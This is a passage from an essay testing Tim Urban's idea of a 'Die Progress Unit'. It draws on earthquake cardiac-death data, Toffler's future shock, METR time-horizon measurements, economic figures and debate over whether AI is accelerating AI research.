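The best-known figures on sudden death come from the earthquake that struck Northridge, near Los Angeles, at 4:31 a.m. on 17 January 1994. Leor, Poole and Kloner (1996), in *Sudden cardiac death triggered by an earthquake*, used coroner's records to count sudden deaths from heart disease in Los Angeles County. The county averaged 4.6 a day in the week before the earthquake and had 24 on the day it struck. Sixteen of the victims died or first felt symptoms within an hour of the initial tremor. Only three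 died during or just after unusual exertion, so physical effort explains few of the deaths.

Over the next six days the average fell to 2.7, below the normal level. Leor and colleagues concluded that emotional stress may trigger cardiac events in people already prone to them. The figures are consistent with this. There were about 19 more deaths than usual on the day of the earthquake and about 11 fewer over the following six days, so over half of the extra deaths may have been among people who would otherwise have died within the week. The county had about nine million residents, so the extra deaths amounted to fewer than one in 400,000.

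Other studies also indicate that earthquakes can trigger heart problems. Leor and Kloner (1996), in *The Northridge earthquake as a trigger for acute myocardial infarction*, found that heart-attack admissions to coronary care units rose by 35% after the earthquake. Kloner (2019), in *Lessons learned about stress and the heart after major earthquakes*, reviewed reports on 13 earthquakes and found links with sudden death, heart attacks and stress cardiomyopathy, among other conditions.

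These people were in danger, or had just been in danger, and an earthquake would have had the same effect in 1750. A traveller with diseased arteries might well die if he thought a lorry was about to hit him, but the cause would be fear, which a charging bull could also provoke. There is no comparable evidence that people die of wonder, and a healthy man from 1750 would very probably survive his tour of 2015.

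### Toffler's future shock

The American writer Alvin Toffler had made a milder claim in *Future Shock* (1970). He argued that people who live through too much change in too short a time suffer stress and disorientation, much as moving to a foreign country causes culture shock. Rather like Urban, he also divided history into units, splitting the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. He argued that people spent about 650 of these lifetimes in caves, and that most of the goods in daily use had appeared in the 800th.

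For medical support, Toffler relied on a scale that the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe had published in 1967. It scored life events by how much adjustment they required, with 100 points for the death of a spouse and 50 for getting married. People with high totals tended to report more illness. Later researchers confirmed a link between stressful events and illness, but usually found that it was weak. They also found that unpleasant events did most of the harm, whereas Toffler argued that change itself was harmful. Doctors do not recognise future shock as an illness. The book has lasted better as social observation, and it helped to popularise the phrase "information overload".

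### Shock as a measure of progress

Reactions can serve as units of measurement. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Gustav Fechner built a scale of sensation by counting just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a weight or light that people could detect. Urban also counts thresholds, but his threshold is death rather than detection. Fechner's method worked because experimenters could repeat the same comparison with many people. In Boing Boing's discussion of *The Road to Superintelligence*, one reader complained that Urban's graph of human progress had no units, and another suggested "kiloadvances".

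In these three cases, people's shock was only loosely related to how far technology had advanced. Cellophane, which amazed Karp Lykov most, was already on sale when he fled into the forest. The false teeth that made people flee a clearing in New Guinea would not have surprised a rich Londoner of 1750. The size of the technological gap did not predict people's reactions either. The Lykovs had missed 42 years and two of them collapsed at the sight of visitors, while Ishi, who had grown up with stone tools, walked among cars without alarm. Reactions differed even within the Lykov family. Dmitry was enchanted by the sawmill, while his father, Karp, struggled to keep the modern world out.

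How much a new technology shocks people also depends on their expectations, which change over time. People who have seen several technologies arrive in their lifetimes, and many more in films, are harder to astonish than people who expect their grandchildren to live as they do. The DPU could therefore get longer even if progress did not slow down.

Shock also depends on how visible a change is. The man from 1750 would notice a mobile phone in the street at once, but someone would have to tell him about the fall in child mortality, and he might not believe it, just as Karp did not believe in the Moon landing. Yet that fall may be the greatest improvement of all. Roughly four in ten children died before the age of five in the eighteenth century, compared with about one in 25 worldwide in 2015. General relativity would take even longer to explain and would probably shock him less than a light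 switch. Some things would hardly surprise him, and another Boing Boing reader thought he would just nod on hearing about today's politics and wars.

The best defence of the DPU is that Urban needs only a rough order of magnitude. His estimates drop 52-fold from the middle interval to the last, and no plausible disagreement about how people would react removes a difference that large. Even if the true middle interval were a third as long as he thought and the last one twice as long, the drop would still be more than eightfold.

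That defence works for the past intervals but makes the unit too imprecise for forecasting. Another sevenfold drop would make the next interval 36 years, but an error of a factor of three in either direction would put it anywhere from 12 to 108 years.

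## The forecast for 2030 against the record since 2015

Urban suggested that 2030 might overwhelm people from 2015 as 2015 would have overwhelmed the man from 1750. Nearly twelve of those fifteen years have passed, long enough to try a shorter version of his experiment, in which a woman leaves in January 2015, the month he published the first part, and arrives in December 2026.

### What the visitor would find

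A time traveller from 2015 would find most of daily life familiar. Cookers, showers and washing machines work as they did, people drive to work on the same roads, and a flight across the Atlantic takes as long as before. Most of the buildings she knew are still standing. About one in four new cars worldwide was electric in 2025, up from fewer than one in a hundred in 2015. In some American and Chinese cities she might see a driverless taxi. She would learn that a pandemic had killed millions and that vaccines had arrived within a year. All of this would shock her far less than five minutes beside a motorway would shock a man from 1750.

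AI would astonish her far more. In January 2015 phones had voice assistants that could set a timer, and no program had beaten a top professional at the board game Go. Now she can describe software in ordinary English and watch an AI system build it, or ask for a legal letter, a song or a film clip. More than a billion people use AI, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

A mathematician might be the most shaken. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof and a version that a computer can check line by line with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only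 in 2025.

She would survive all this, partly because she already had the idea of a machine that talks. The film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system, came out in 2013. These twelve years fall far short of a DPU in daily life, though they may come much closer in mathematics and programming.

### How fast AI has improved

The best-known measure of AI's progress is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to find the length at which its chance of success is 50%. The 50% is an average, and the chance of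 success varies between tasks of similar length. Among tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, by November 2026. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The two end points alone give a doubling every 4.2 months, but METR switched to new and harder tasks in between.

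The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks. Doubling times moved by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A doubling is also not always the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician Fithian (2026), found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

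METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained. METR compares the models with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. Models do worse when success is harder to define. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

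*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, this time requiring 80% success. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. By Naam's ratios, OpenAI's data on its own work implied about 12 minutes and Google's about nine. Naam discusses the objection that impossible requests in the companies' data could account for part of the gap, but a difference of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain away entirely. The gap helps explain how AI can prove famous conjectures while most offices have changed little.

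### The economy

The economic gains from AI so far would disappoint anyone expecting a DPU. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the stock-market boom, the gain is about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

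The same month, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That was at the low end of the range for the previous two years. At 2.1% a year, output per hour takes 33 years to double.

If a DPU is a hundredfold rise in world output, twelve years at the recent pace of growth bring about a tenth of one.

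These figures might lag behind the technology. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. A similar delay with AI would explain the weak figures, but it would also make a transformed world by 2030 less likely.

### Has the rate of progress doubled?

Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade implies that progress was twice as fast in 2025 as in 2015. Testing this requires a measure of progress whose growth rate is known for both years.

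Productivity is the broadest candidate. US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, so a doubled rate would be 3%. The latest figure, 2.1%, is an improvement but only about the average since 1947.

Kurzweil's best data series was computing per dollar, and by 2001 he reported that it was doubling every year. In *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that computing per dollar for graphics chips, which now run most AI, doubled only about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. That is enormous progress, but slower than Kurzweil reported.

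AI progress has sped up by much more than his rule requires. Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, so a doubling time of 3.6 months means their growth rate has nearly doubled within a few years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speed-up on three measures. The institute warned that these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can therefore train models by trial and error. A fourth measure, which uses unusual machine-learning problems, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

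None of these series measures progress as a whole. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even AI capability has no scale with equal units, as temperature does with degrees Celsius. Without such a scale, whether progress has doubled in speed depends on the measure chosen. Kurzweil's rule underestimates recent progress in AI and overestimates change in the economy, and nobody can test it for progress overall.

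### Why people who lived through it feel less

A time traveller sees all the change between two dates at once, while everyone else sees it gradually. A tenfold improvement over twelve years is about 21% a year, and people compare each version with the one before. ChatGPT amazed many users in late 2022. Four years later, users complain about the mistakes of far better systems. Someone who lived from 1870 to 1970 went from horse-drawn cabs to the Moon landings without the shock that Urban imagines.

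The absence of public shock is therefore not evidence of how much has changed, since people would be just as calm after twelve uneventful years as after twelve years of great change.

Written forecasts are more informative, because people cannot quietly adjust them afterwards. One from January 2026 shows that even people who follow AI for a living struggle to judge its pace over a few months. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, METR estimated about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, for a model released two and a half months after the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) decided that her forecast was much too low. METR's November figure, measured on harder tasks, was 27 hours, which is close to her forecast.

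### Whether AI is now speeding up AI

Urban's argument ended with machines that improve themselves, and METR has looked for signs of this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A small team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

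The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

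Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and better software. Compute is still growing at its old rate, so if each had contributed half of past progress, software would have to advance three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

Better software takes researchers' labour and computer time for experiments. In a simple model that weights these equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

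If better models then speed up research further, progress compounds. Cotra says that the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that a single step up in the rate could look the same. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of notes that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist still updates, gives a detailed version of this objection. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, but the company may have received the same boost a year later, and neither company has yet doubled its pace twice.

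Anthropic's unreleased models provide some evidence against the simplest alternative, a one-time jump in capability with no later change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone would fit such a jump at the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, but argues that the internal models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fitted quite well. Ord's possibility, a lasting step up to a new steady pace, remains open because it would also produce faster progress after the jump.

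A year of data is not enough to show whether Anthropic's speedup was a single step or is compounding. At the end of 2027, Anthropic should still be moving at about twice its old pace if there was a single step, and much faster if the gains compound.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), of the research group Forethought, breaks the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's report greatly strengthens the case for the first link but adds much less support for the second, because a shortage of computer time for experiments could still limit the speed-up. He concludes that it "could still go either way".

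AI could change enormously by 2030 even without compounding. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 40,000 hours in January 2030, or 20 years of full-time work. If the doubling time returns to seven months, roughly the pace of 2019 to 2025, they will reach about seven months of full-time work. Both projections cover tidy tasks with checkable answers. To shock a visitor from 2015 as Urban imagined, the results would also have to transform homes, streets and hospitals within three years, and there is little sign of that yet.

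### Would it be too great a coincidence?

The essayist Freddie deBoer argues that such forecasts are improbable. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years and may last at least another 50,000. A life of 100 years is a tiny part of that span, so he thinks it very unlikely that any particular lifetime contains the most important period in history. He adds that people tend to overrate their own times.

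Scott Alexander quotes and answers this argument in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that deBoer's reasoning works for asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any century, but not for inventions, which depend on people and on earlier inventions. About 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive today, and he estimates that about 15% of all technological and economic progress, in proportional terms, has happened in deBoer's lifetime. Changes on the scale of farming or industry have happened twice, so he doubles the 15% and puts the chance of another in a given lifetime at about 30%, before considering any evidence about AI.

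That figure is rough and may be too high. World output has about tripled in deBoer's lifetime, which Alexander counts as 20% of all proportional growth. In David Roodman's output series, a tripling is only about a tenth of the proportional growth since 10,000 BC. Doubling that gives 20% rather than 30%. With either number, such a change would not be an absurd coincidence. Someone using deBoer's reasoning in 1750 would also not have expected an industrial revolution.

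Alexander's estimate offers less help with Urban's date, because a 30% chance spread evenly over an 80-year life leaves less than 6% for the fifteen years from 2015 to 2030. But Alexander stresses that such starting estimates should change quickly with evidence. METR's findings are a reason to raise the estimate, and how far depends largely on whether Anthropic's speed-up compounds.
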